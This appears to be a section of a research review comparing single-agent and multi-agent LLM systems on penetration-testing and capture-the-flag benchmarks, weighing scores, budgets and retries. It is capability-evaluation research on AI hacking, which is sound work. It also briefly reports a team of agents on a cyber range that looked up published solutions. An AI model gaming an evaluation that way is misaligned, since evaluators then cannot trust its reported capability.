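*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, which the pair built before their comparison of team designs. A coordinator plans the attack and can run commands itself or delegate to sandbox agents, each with its own context. These agents share one container, so each can use files and logins that another has obtained. A validation agent then runs the proposed exploit to check that it works.

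MAPTA's best-known result is on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 small web applications with hidden flags. It solved 80 of them (76.9%) for $21.38 in total. Despite the paper's title, a single agent produced this score, because David and Gervais switched off the sandbox and validation agents for the benchmark and ran only the coordinator. They considered a single agent appropriate because the applications were fairly simple and the agent had no source code to read.

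Other researchers have nonetheless treated MAPTA's score as a multi-agent result. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran Codex with GPT-5 on the same benchmark without security-specific additions. It solved 67.3% of the challenges per pass and 77.9% at least once in two passes. They attribute MAPTA's lead of 9.6 percentage points over the one-pass result to its architecture, including its multi-agent roles. But the comparison is really between two single agents. MAPTA also ran at high reasoning effort and Codex at medium, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge, and Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that effort and budgets were unequal.

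David and Gervais used the full team only to audit ten popular open-source applications, with access to the source code. It reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. They report that every finding came with a working exploit. The result is useful for defenders, but David and Gervais did not run the coordinator alone on the same applications for comparison. The total number of flaws in the applications is also unknown, so the team's success rate cannot be calculated or compared with another system's.

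The division of labour, measured in tokens, varied widely between audits. Two audits tied for the most findings, with six each. In one of them, the sandbox agents processed about 7.3 million tokens and the coordinator only 0.3 million, so delegation kept most of the detail out of the coordinator's context. In the other, the sandbox agents processed only about 0.4 million. In the most expensive audit, which found one vulnerability, the coordinator processed about 4 million tokens and the sandbox agents under 0.6 million. The sandbox agents also processed most of the tokens in all four audits that found nothing, so delegating most of the work did not reliably turn up flaws.

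### D-CIPHER with and without its planner

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test of team structure among these four projects. A planner divides a capture-the-flag challenge into tasks and assigns each to a new executor with an empty context. The executor does the work and returns a short summary. An optional third agent, the auto-prompter, explores the challenge beforehand and writes the planner's opening instructions. All the agents share one software environment and a budget of $3 per challenge.

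With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER's best scores were 22.0% on NYU CTF Bench (200 challenges), 22.5% on Cybench and 44.0% on a set of 50 HackTheBox challenges. EnIGMA, an earlier single agent with specialised interactive tools, had scored 13.5%, 20.0% and 26.0%. D-CIPHER's scores were records at the time, but some of the margins were small. On Cybench, it solved nine tasks and EnIGMA solved eight. On HackTheBox, a plainer single agent that Udeshi and colleagues reran scored 38.0%, three challenges fewer than D-CIPHER. With GPT-4o, D-CIPHER was one percentage point ahead of EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench, tied on Cybench and slightly behind on HackTheBox.

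The ablation is more informative than the records. Udeshi and colleagues removed the planner and had a single executor, using the same model, attempt each challenge from the auto-prompter's instructions. On NYU CTF Bench, the score fell from 19.0% (38 tasks) to 14.0% (28) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 10.5% (21) to 9.0% (18) with GPT-4o. The planner also raised the average cost of a solved challenge, from $0.36 to $0.52 with Claude and from $0.11 to $0.22 with GPT-4o.

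Even the larger drop, from 38 to 28, could be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2, though a paired test could give a much lower one. Agents' results vary a lot from run to run. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on XBOW, it solved 70 challenges each time, but it solved 22 challenges in only one of the two runs.

The team could also keep trying for longer. A single executor had to stop after 100 rounds of action, while the planner could start another executor with 100 new rounds as long as money remained. This may matter because Claude usually failed by running out of budget rather than by giving up. Some of the planner's benefit could therefore come from having a second attempt, which a simple restart would also provide.

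Another comparison from the same paper favours the team more strongly. D-CIPHER scored its 22.0% (44 challenges) without the auto-prompter, while the plainer single agent that its agents build on scored 13.0% (26 challenges) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A gap this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.03. But the researchers had also improved the prompts, and 22.0% was the better result of the two team versions they tried. The planner probably helped Claude on these tasks, but it is uncertain by how much.

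Good planning didn't make up for weak execution. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner but used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executor, the score fell to 13.0%, no better than the simpler single agent running Sonnet. Incalmo did well with small models as planners, but it used reliable programs to carry out the plans. Splitting up the work could also hurt performance. In one cryptography challenge, each new executor had to re-examine files that an earlier one had already read, which led to errors. EnIGMA solved that challenge by refining one script in a single context.

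### Which results compare a team with a single agent?

Only the D-CIPHER ablation compares a team with a single agent on the same model and essentially the same tools. The ARTEMIS comparison with Codex uses the same model and closely related agents, but ARTEMIS had extra memory, triage and far more time. The remaining results either compare whole systems or don't involve a team of language models.

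| Comparison | Result | Same model? | Same tools? | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER with and without its planner | 19.0% against 14.0%; 10.5% against 9.0% | Yes | Essentially | More rounds of action for the team |
| ARTEMIS against Codex | 53.2 against 38.6 points | Yes, GPT-5 | No | Ten hours against under 20 minutes; notes, restarts and triage |
| Mixed-model ARTEMIS against CyAgent | 95.2 against 23.6 points | Only in part | No | Five supervisor models, as well as the differences above |
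| D-CIPHER against EnIGMA | 19.0% against 13.5% | Same family | No | Different tools and prompts |
| Incalmo against the shell agent | 37 against 3 networks | Yes | No | High-level tasks, exploit library and network records; no team of models |
| MAPTA against Codex on XBOW | 76.9% against 67.3% | Yes, GPT-5 | No | Reasoning effort and budget; both were single agents |

In the D-CIPHER ablation, the team solved 1.4 times as many tasks as the single agent with one model and 1.2 times as many with the other. Those ratios are well below the 4.3 reported for HPTSA, although the tasks and models differed. Incalmo's twelvefold gain shows how much a poor scaffold can hold back a single agent. An evaluator who tested only the shell agent would have badly underestimated Claude Sonnet 4, and could have corrected the mistake without adding a second model.

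## The case that a well-built single agent does as well

If a better scaffold can achieve much of what a team achieves, evaluators could put their effort into building one good agent rather than a team. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued for single agents in general, drawing on experience at Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin. For hacking, the main evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who ran 13 open-source frameworks, ten of them teams, and two plain coding agents on the same web challenges. Each plain agent outscored seven of the ten teams. Two teams beat all the single agents, though by a margin that could be due to chance.

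### The argument for keeping everything in one context

A sub-agent has only the information another agent gives it. In Yan's example, two agents each build half of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misreads its instructions and draws the background of a different game, the other makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine the two. Giving both agents the full history prevents some of these mistakes. But agents working at the same time still can't see each other's choices, and every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down. The simplest remedy is to use one agent working in one continuous context.

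The argument applies well to exploitation, which proceeds by small experiments. An odd error message may mean little to an agent unless it read the source of the login page 20 steps earlier. A single agent has both in its context. In a team, the agent that saw the message must realise that it matters and report it. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a study of general tasks, found that multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as a single agent. It attributes this to roles that developers fixed before anyone understood the task.

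Limited context, the traditional objection to using a single agent for a long attack, has become less of a problem. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Code had a context of 200,000 tokens and Codex had one of 272,000. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes cyber evaluations in which Claude Code had 262,144 tokens and no fixed limit on turns. Many single-target tasks fit in contexts of this size.

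Longer tasks don't fit in a single context window. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and most other popular coding agents share the same basic loop and have to compact (summarise) their context in long sessions. In *SWE-Milestone*, Claude Code did this when its context was about 80% full, and Codex at about 90%. The agent then continues from the summary, which is in effect a handover note to itself.

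*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what such notes lose. Writers tend to leave out an observation whose meaning is still unclear, because they have no reason to think it matters. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the two strongest models wrote from the full record, within the same 300-character limit, they recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. Scaffolds can therefore avoid much of the loss by keeping the raw log outside the context, whether they run one agent or several.

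Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, partly revised the earlier position and now supports teams in which one agent does all the writing and the others advise it or check its work. At Cognition, a separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. The review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, partly because models miss details in long contexts.

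*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in question-answering experiments. A single agent was usually the best default when both designs had the same thinking budget, but teams became competitive when the researchers corrupted the single agent's context with misleading material. Failed commands and false leads could corrupt an agent's context in a similar way during a long attack.

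### Fifteen systems on the same 22 challenges

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* tests the argument on hacking tasks. Peng and colleagues chose 13 frameworks with public code and distinct designs, some built for competitions. They classed ten as teams and three as single agents. As baselines, they added two coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, each with a short prompt and general-purpose tools. All 15 systems ran the same DeepSeek model in the main comparison.

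The targets were 22 web applications from the XBOW benchmark (nine easy, nine medium and four hard), and the agents could not see the source code. Each system attempted each challenge twice, and the researchers reset the target and cleared the agent's history before each attempt. People read all 660 of the resulting logs. Including the follow-up experiments, more than 15 people with security backgrounds spent over four months reading more than 1,500 logs.

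A solve earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one. Both attempts counted, so the maximum was

2 × (9 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 5) = 130.

The number of solves in the last column follows from the points.

| System | Design | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) | Solves in 44 attempts (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 | 34 |
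| LuaN1ao | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent, on Kimi CLI | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI baseline | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code baseline | Single agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent, on Claude Code | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrike | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 23 |
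| newmapta | Team | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | Team | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 20 |
| Cruiser | Team | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | Team | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| sub-agent | Team | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | Team | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| PentestGPT | Team | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The median score was 45 for the ten teams and 69 for the five single agents. A coding agent with a terminal and a short prompt was therefore a better choice than most of the purpose-built teams.

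It was also about as good as the purpose-built single agents. XBow-Comp adds a library of security skills to Kimi CLI and scored only five points more than Kimi CLI alone. Tinyctfer adds its own rules to Claude Code and scored one point less than Claude Code alone. Tinyctfer required the model to run its tests through Python scripts, so the model had to write, run and debug a program for a check that the baseline did with one terminal command. In one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that the application had blocked an input, while the baseline kept the full reply, which showed why the input was blocked.

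The results at the top of the table are less favourable to single agents. CTFSOLVER succeeded in 34 attempts and XBow-Comp in 30, but a gap that size would arise by chance nearly half the time if the attempts were independent. LuaN1ao had as many successes as XBow-Comp but scored six points more because more of them were on harder challenges. The scores are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's table of running times lists 16 easy and 13 medium solves for the Kimi CLI baseline, which would raise its total from 72 to 76.

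Two follow-up experiments make it less likely that the lead was luck. In one, Peng and colleagues reran six frameworks without their knowledge bases, the stores of attack documents that agents can consult. LuaN1ao scored 90 and CTFSOLVER 84, against 71 for XBow-Comp. In the other, CTFSOLVER outscored XBow-Comp with four of the five models tried in both. A good single agent clearly beat the typical team, but the best teams were probably somewhat better. Those few teams matter more than the median team to an evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do.

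### Why most of the teams did badly

The logs contain many examples of the handover problems that Yan describes. CHYing has one agent that writes attack scripts and another that runs security tools, but its main agent rarely called the second, so most of the tools went unused. Its planner usually offered two approaches with a confidence level for each, but the main agent often took the higher-rated one and ignored the other, which left the team without a fallback. The agents also communicated in ordinary prose that followed a template, and they lost details and the connections between them over successive messages.

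H-Pentest has three planners, one for overall supervision, one for strategy and one for the wording of attacks. The agent doing the work could receive advice from several of them at the same stage, and this advice sometimes conflicted. One planner's suggestions also sometimes led the agent to pursue a single approach too far.

In the framework called sub-agent, a planner gives tasks to an executor. When a task failed, the executor returned too little information to show what it had tried, and the planner often issued nearly the same task again. The team's only successful hard attempt took 801 tool calls.

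Cruiser repeated itself in a different way. Its reviewer proposed four steps at a time, but the executor carried out only the first before the reviewer wrote four more, which filled the context with near-duplicates. Another component checked only every sixth round for findings worth sharing and missed most of what happened in between. VulnBot moved through three fixed phases, so anything it overlooked during reconnaissance was missing from the later ones.

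Several of these teams also had faults that would have hurt a single agent just as much:

- CHYing's developers wrote a tool for saving findings but never connected it to any agent. When the context grew too long, the scaffold kept only the last ten messages. The system also produced false flags on nine of the 22 challenges.
- H-Pentest began summarising once its history passed 6,400 tokens, about a thirtieth of the context that Claude Code had in *SWE-Milestone*.
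- VulnBot stalled when a command waited for someone to answer a prompt.
- Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57 without its knowledge base, whose sample passwords had led it astray at login pages.

Four of the five single agents had the advantage of running on Claude Code or Kimi CLI, mature products with well-developed memory management. None of the teams ran on either. CyberStrike, the only single agent whose developers built it from scratch, scored 55, while the team newmapta scored 54. The gap between the medians may therefore come more from the quality of the underlying software than from the number of agents. A fairer test would run the same coding agent with and without a planner directing it.

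### How the best teams avoided these problems

CTFSOLVER avoids the handover problem by having its agents communicate very little. An explorer first maps the website, and the scaffold runs stored scripts for some known flaws. If those fail, several identically configured workers start at the same time, each with a different suggestion about where the weakness might be. Each has at most 30 rounds, and the first success ends the run. Peng and colleagues consider this stage closer to a set of independent single agents than to a coordinated team. CTFSOLVER's score, the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence for using a planner to manage specialists, as HPTSA does. It is also unclear how much of CTFSOLVER's lead came simply from making more attempts.

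Short contexts also save tokens, because a model rereads its whole context in every round. Suppose each round adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent working for 100 rounds reads about 5 million tokens in total, while four workers with 25 rounds each read about 1.3 million. This helps to explain why CTFSOLVER averaged 111 model calls per solved medium challenge and XBow-Comp only 47, yet both used about 1.5 million tokens. (These averages leave out failed attempts.)

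LuaN1ao's agents share information through a structured memory. One graph holds the tasks and their dependencies. Another links each piece of evidence to the hypothesis it supports and to any vulnerability that follows from it. After each task, one agent reviews the result and updates the memory. If a line of attack has failed, another agent replans that part. A later agent can look up an early finding without relying on a chain of summaries. LuaN1ao scored highest on the hard challenges, but it took an average of 54 minutes to solve a medium challenge, compared with 11 for the Claude Code baseline and 10 for CTFSOLVER.

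An agent can keep notes without benefiting from them. Tinyctfer's logs show that it wrote in its notebook often but read it only twice. One time the run was already ending, and the other time the agent returned to a fruitless line of attack because of what it read. SickHackShark, the team that tied with XBow-Comp, puts its saved notes back into the model's context in every round.

It is hard to tell how much the memory contributed. On one challenge that required combining several flaws, five of 30 attempts succeeded, one each by CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao, SickHackShark and the two plain baselines. Peng and colleagues attribute CTFSOLVER's success to a lucky exchange between two workers, but they credit memory for LuaN1ao's and SickHackShark's, because both had also recorded the right combination in their failed attempts. That is a reasonable reading of the logs, but the plain baselines had no such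 memory and succeeded just as often.

### Limits of the comparison

The systems did not have equal budgets. Peng and colleagues kept each framework's own limit on rounds where it had one, and otherwise set one based on successful runs at similar tasks. XBow-Comp had 100 rounds, while CTFSOLVER had 30 for each of several workers. These limits didn't always favour the team. When CTFSOLVER ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one worker found the flaw and the place to attack but reached its limit before it could finish. David and Gervais, among others, have since compared designs under matched budgets.

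The targets also suited an agent working in a single context. Each was one web application in one container, and Peng and colleagues warn that such tests can't support conclusions about planning across a network. Claude Code and Kimi CLI usually had to compact their context only on the hard challenges, so they kept their full history on most tasks. An agent exploring thousands of machines, as ARTEMIS did, would have to compact its context repeatedly.

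Some tasks on a single target may favour a team too. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compared a team that included a validator with a single agent, both running GPT-5. The team's success rate was higher by 36 percentage points in reverse engineering, 40 in exploiting compiled programs and 28 in cryptography. On one memory-corruption challenge, the single agent succeeded 20% of the time and the team 80%. The paper credits the validator, whose rejections made the team abandon ideas that weren't working, while the single agent often kept to a plausible early plan. This fits Cognition's experience that a separate reviewer catches mistakes. But the single agent had no external validator, and giving it one might have closed part of the gap without a full team.

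### Is a coding agent a single agent?

Some of these systems are hard to classify as single agents or teams. XBow-Comp includes a sub-agent, but DeepSeek never called it, so Peng and colleagues classed the system as a single agent. When they ran the same software on Claude Opus 4.6, it worked as a team, with the main agent frequently calling the sub-agent on a few of the harder challenges. On one of those challenges, the sub-agent succeeded after starting with a clean context, without the main agent's failed attempts.

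Claude Code is harder to classify because its developer has not published the source code. Peng and colleagues counted any system built on it as a single agent unless the system's developers had defined other agents, but Claude Code can start sub-agents itself. In June 2025, Yan wrote that these sub-agents usually answered a question and never worked in parallel with the main agent. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the code of 11 coding agents, using a leaked or otherwise circulated copy for Claude Code. They describe Claude Code as the most developed example of coordinating sub-agents, and Aider as having none by design. The Claude Code baseline and Tinyctfer may therefore have been able to use sub-agents despite being labelled single agents, although Peng and colleagues report no such calls.

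Reviewers also disagree about which purpose-built systems are single agents. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists ARACNE, AutoAttacker and CHECKMATE as single-agent systems, while Peng and colleagues list three agent roles for each. A count of studies that favour teams could therefore change depending on whose labels are used. Evaluators can avoid this problem by recording how many contexts were used to make decisions in each run, and by switching off sub-agents in any run reported as a single-agent baseline.

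## Whether the gain comes from coordination or from extra attempts

Most of the teams that beat a single agent also had more tries at the task. One HPTSA run could include nine specialist runs, CTFSOLVER starts several workers at once, and D-CIPHER's planner can replace an executor that has used up its rounds. If the extra tries produce the gain, evaluators could get the same result by running a single agent several times, without building a planner. In one controlled study that compared the two approaches on hacking tasks, repeated attempts beat every coordinated design, but the planner could not try again after a wrong guess.

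### Five designs on the same 20 targets

David and Gervais wrote 20 small vulnerable programs, ten of them web services in Python and ten network services in C, and planted a different type of flaw in each. They ran five designs on every program with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), both with and without the source code, for a total of 600 runs. They kept the prompts, tools, verifier and run limits the same throughout. A finding counted as validated if the agent named the right type of flaw and its exploit passed the check.

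The single agent can keep testing suspected flaws from its list until an exploit succeeds, while the central planner must stop after its first choice.

| Design | Suspected flaws it may test | Validated findings, of 120 runs (derived) | Validated success | Cost per validated finding | Cost per run (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its whole list | 61 | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.029 |
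| Three independent agents | Three whole lists | 77 | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.092 |
| Peer voting | Two | 55 | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.097 |
| Central planner | One | 44 | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.042 |
| Hybrid | Two | 62 | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.080 |

Designs that test more suspicions (second column) generally ranked higher. The design that tests one suspicion came last, those that test two or a whole list came in the middle, and the one that tests three lists came first. The central planner may therefore have lost to the single agent mainly because it stopped after one wrong guess. David and Gervais could have tested this directly with a planner that works through its whole list, but they did not run one.

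Access to the source code made a bigger difference than the choice of design. Across all designs, agents succeeded in 67.0% of runs with the source code (whitebox) and 32.7% of runs without it (blackbox). The type of target mattered even more. Agents succeeded in 74.3% of runs on the web services and 25.3% of runs on the C programs.

Independent attempts helped mostly in the blackbox tests, where they produced 32 validated findings in 60 runs, compared with the single agent's 20. That is a gain of 20 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3). In the whitebox tests they produced 45, compared with 41, a gain of 6.7 points (0 to 15) that could be due to chance.

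The results for each target suggest why. When agents had the source code, they exploited nine targets in every run and four in none, whatever the design or model, so more attempts could make a difference on only the other seven. Without the code, they always exploited two targets and never exploited seven, which left 11 where another attempt might succeed.

### What the extra attempts were worth

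The independent design cost about 3.1 times as much per run as the single agent. Across 120 runs, it cost $7.47 more and produced 16 more validated findings, so each extra finding cost about $0.47. That is eight times the single agent's average of $0.058 per finding, but still cheap for anyone who needs the finding.

Three attempts might have been expected to achieve much more. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts fully independent, a single agent with a 50.8% success rate would solve

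1 − (1 − 0.508)³ ≈ 88%

of them at least once in three attempts. The independent design reached only 64.2%, because failures clustered on the same targets.

The clustering accounts for nearly the whole shortfall. David and Gervais publish success rates for each target, pooled over all designs and models. Applying the same formula to each target separately and then averaging gives about 63%. The pooled rates are only a proxy for the single agent's own, but their average of 49.8% is very close to its 50.8%. By setting, the calculation gives 77% whitebox and 49% blackbox, also close to the 75.0% and 53.3% the agents achieved.

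So the independent team performed about as well as a single agent that runs three times and keeps the best result. A coordinated team that costs as much as three single-agent runs therefore has to score above 64.2% to show a gain from coordination. No coordinated design in this study did better than repeated single-agent runs of similar cost. Peer voting cost slightly more than the three independent agents and scored 18 points lower. The hybrid cost as much as 2.7 single-agent runs and scored 51.7%, while two single-agent runs would reach about 59% by the same calculation. The planner cost 1.4 times as much as one single-agent run and scored lower.

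More attempts of the same kind also help only up to a point. On four of the C programs, no design produced a validated finding in any run. When agents had the source code, they named the right type of flaw in 49 of 60 runs on these programs, but none produced an exploit that passed the check. A fourth or fifth copy of the agent would probably fail in the same way, so better tools or a more capable model would be more promising.

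Some published single-agent scores already include repeated attempts. According to *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, OpenAI's system cards for its GPT-5 series report capture-the-flag results as pass@12, calculated from 16 runs per task. Such a score already includes most of the gain from independent attempts, so only coordination could raise it much further.

### Why these results do not refute HPTSA

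The central planner in this study is a much weaker design than HPTSA. Unlike HPTSA's manager, it can't send another specialist or give better instructions when one fails.

David and Gervais's agents were also less specialized than HPTSA's. David and Gervais write that several of their agents' labels indicate a stage in the workflow rather than different instructions, whereas HPTSA's specialists had their own documents and, in some cases, their own tools.

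The targets also left a planner little to do. Each had between 15 and 44 lines of code, one flaw and one known address to attack. HPTSA's planner, by contrast, had to explore a real web application and decide which pages were worth attacking. Programs this short also fit in one agent's context, so a team gains nothing by splitting up the reading. David and Gervais made 60 further runs on two programs of more than 10,000 lines, but they base no main conclusions on those runs because they covered only two programs.

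The study weakens the common reading that HPTSA's 4.3-fold gain comes entirely from coordination. The figure compares one run of a team with one run of a single agent, so part of the gain may come from the extra tries inside each team run. However, HPTSA did poorly when its specialists were chosen at random, which suggests that extra tries also need good direction.

### General-purpose agents with equal budgets

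Three studies outside security tried to remove the advantage that teams get from extra computation. The broadest, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. It compared a single agent with teams of independent agents, teams of debating peers, teams with a central planner and a hybrid design, and split the same total number of steps among the agents in each team. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning, office work, software repair and work in a terminal.

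Across all six, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the central planner 46.3%, the debating peers 47.7% and the hybrid 45.2%. The differences were much larger on some individual tasks. In financial analysis, where agents can research separate parts of a question, the planner raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a crafting game where each step depends on the last, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%.

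Terminal-Bench is the closest of these benchmarks to hacking. Agents type commands to carry out system administration, security and machine-learning tasks. The single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, the independent agents 35.0% and the central planner 27.8%. Unlike the planner that David and Gervais tested, this one works in several rounds and can respond to what its agents report. The result is therefore evidence against planners that can retry, but it is weak evidence because each combination of model and design ran on only 20 tasks and each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

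The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the planner. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the planner must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. If so, the teams' average results look worse, because they used more tokens without achieving more.

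Independent agents did worst in Kim and colleagues' study, succeeding only 37.0% of the time, but best in David and Gervais's. This is probably mainly because Kim and colleagues' scaffold joins the agents' outputs without choosing among them, so a correct answer can arrive alongside wrong ones. By contrast, David and Gervais's scaffold runs each exploit and gives priority to one that works. Repeated attempts help when a reliable check can identify a successful one, and exploitation often provides such a check.

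In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The teams worked through steps in sequence, divided the question into parts, took on different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The scores below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

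| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team | Independent answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (roles) | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason at all, so the debate's lead there means little. The single agent was ahead at 1,000, and the difference had almost disappeared at 10,000. But the single agent and the group could use very different numbers of tokens under the same limit. On one set of questions with a limit of 10,000, the open model Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 tokens as a single agent and 5,571 as a group of independent agents, and scored 26.3% both ways. The group may have gained nothing from the extra tokens because the judge had no way to test the answers.

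Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents pass to one another. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, which holds because summarising or rewriting information can't add to it. An ideal agent that reads all of C can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only M.

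The condition that M comes from C alone does not hold in hacking, because each agent sends its own commands to the target and sees the replies. Its messages can therefore contain facts that the single agent never discovered. The inequality still implies that an ideal single agent would do at least as well as the team if it had seen everything the team saw. But a real single agent would have to think of the same commands, pay for them and keep all the output in its context.

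The third study tests whether a team needs separate contexts. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had one agent play, in turn, every role in teams designed by a program, all within a single conversation. The division of work stayed the same, but each role could see everything the others had done. On six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering with GPT-4o mini, the single agent scored between 3.7 points lower and 1.0 point higher than the teams.

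The single agent was also usually cheaper. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, it cost $0.70, compared with $1.13 for the team. A model provider can store its processing of a shared conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier part for each role. However, Xu and colleagues calculated these savings by assuming an ideal cache, rather than measuring them from real bills.

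A useful control for HPTSA, based on the method of Xu and colleagues, would be a single agent that works through the instructions and documents of all six specialists in one context. If it matched the team, the gain would come from the specialists' knowledge, and separate agents would be unnecessary. It might well do worse, because full web pages and scan results for six specialists would soon fill the context. The benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used mostly involve short problems that don't fill the context.

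The difference in scale is the main reason for caution about all three studies. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while AISI's standard limit for a cyber task is 2.5 million tokens in total. The studies are good evidence that coordination adds overhead and that a team's advantage can shrink when the single agent gets a similar budget. They are much weaker evidence about attacks that take hundreds of commands, where a single agent may lose track of its own findings.

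Coordination also gave no advantage in one longer hacking test. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 for about eight hours on a simulated network of 15 machines with 27 flags. The model captured 14 flags as a single agent and 14 as a main agent with isolated helpers. A team whose agents could talk to each other captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted only 14 of them. These are the best results for each design, and the designs had similar amounts of time but not necessarily similar budgets. The tie is still notable because a network of several machines should give a team more work to divide up than a single program does.

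### Retries that build on earlier failures

A planner with specialists can use one failure to guide the next attempt, which independent attempts can't do. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, tested a simple version of this without a team. In their benchmark, an agent has to find a flaw in open-source software, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch. When an attempt failed, they started a fresh one with a summary of the first and an explanation of why it had not passed.

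The second attempt raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.1% to 41.2% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%. It succeeded on about 11% of the tasks Opus had failed and 5% of those Sonnet had failed. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the feedback, because tasks that fail once "overwhelmingly fail again" without it. But they give no success rate for second attempts without feedback, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the feedback.

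Unguided retries can solve a substantial share of the challenges that a first attempt failed. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex twice on the XBOW challenges, the second run had no information from the first but solved 11 of the 34 challenges that the first had failed. The benchmarks are too different to compare the percentages directly, but this result shows why any test of guided retries needs unguided retries as a control.

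Even if guided retries prove better, a team may not be necessary. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, one agent worked at a time and the scaffold passed on a note. HPTSA's manager also chooses a specialist, and nobody has yet measured how much that choice adds beyond the note.

### The experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would compare a planner that can retry with repeated runs of a single agent, plotting the share of tasks each solves against total spending, including the planner's own tokens and every failed run. Both would use the same model, targets, verifier and web page filter, and the single agent would have all the specialists' tools and documents. Each would continue until it solved the task or ran out of budget.

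If the planner's curve were higher at the same spending, coordination would be adding something that extra attempts don't. If the curves coincided, extra attempts would explain the gain. The curves might cross, with the single agent ahead at low budgets because it solves easy tasks cheaply, and the planner ahead at higher budgets because it stops repeating failed ideas. A third curve, for a single agent that restarts with a note about its earlier attempts, would separate the value of memory from that of a planner.

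A badly chosen spending limit for each single-agent run would make repeated runs look useless. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 0.4% of tasks with a limit of $1 and 19.2% with $10. Ten $1 runs could therefore solve at most 4% of tasks between them, far fewer than one $10 run. Gemini 3 Pro solved 17.4% with $5 and 22.6% with $10, so for that model two shorter runs might do better than one long one. The fairest test would try several limits and use the best one for each design.

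*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that longer runs and more runs both brought diminishing returns for an agent running a Qwen coding model on capture-the-flag tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling Model E's token limit barely helped, although the model had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Restarting an agent that keeps repeating the same steps may help more than giving it extra tokens.

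*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) works out which completed runs would have succeeded under a lower spending limit. Evaluators could therefore get the whole curve of success against budget from one set of long runs, rather than testing each budget separately, provided the agents don't change their behaviour according to how much money they have left.

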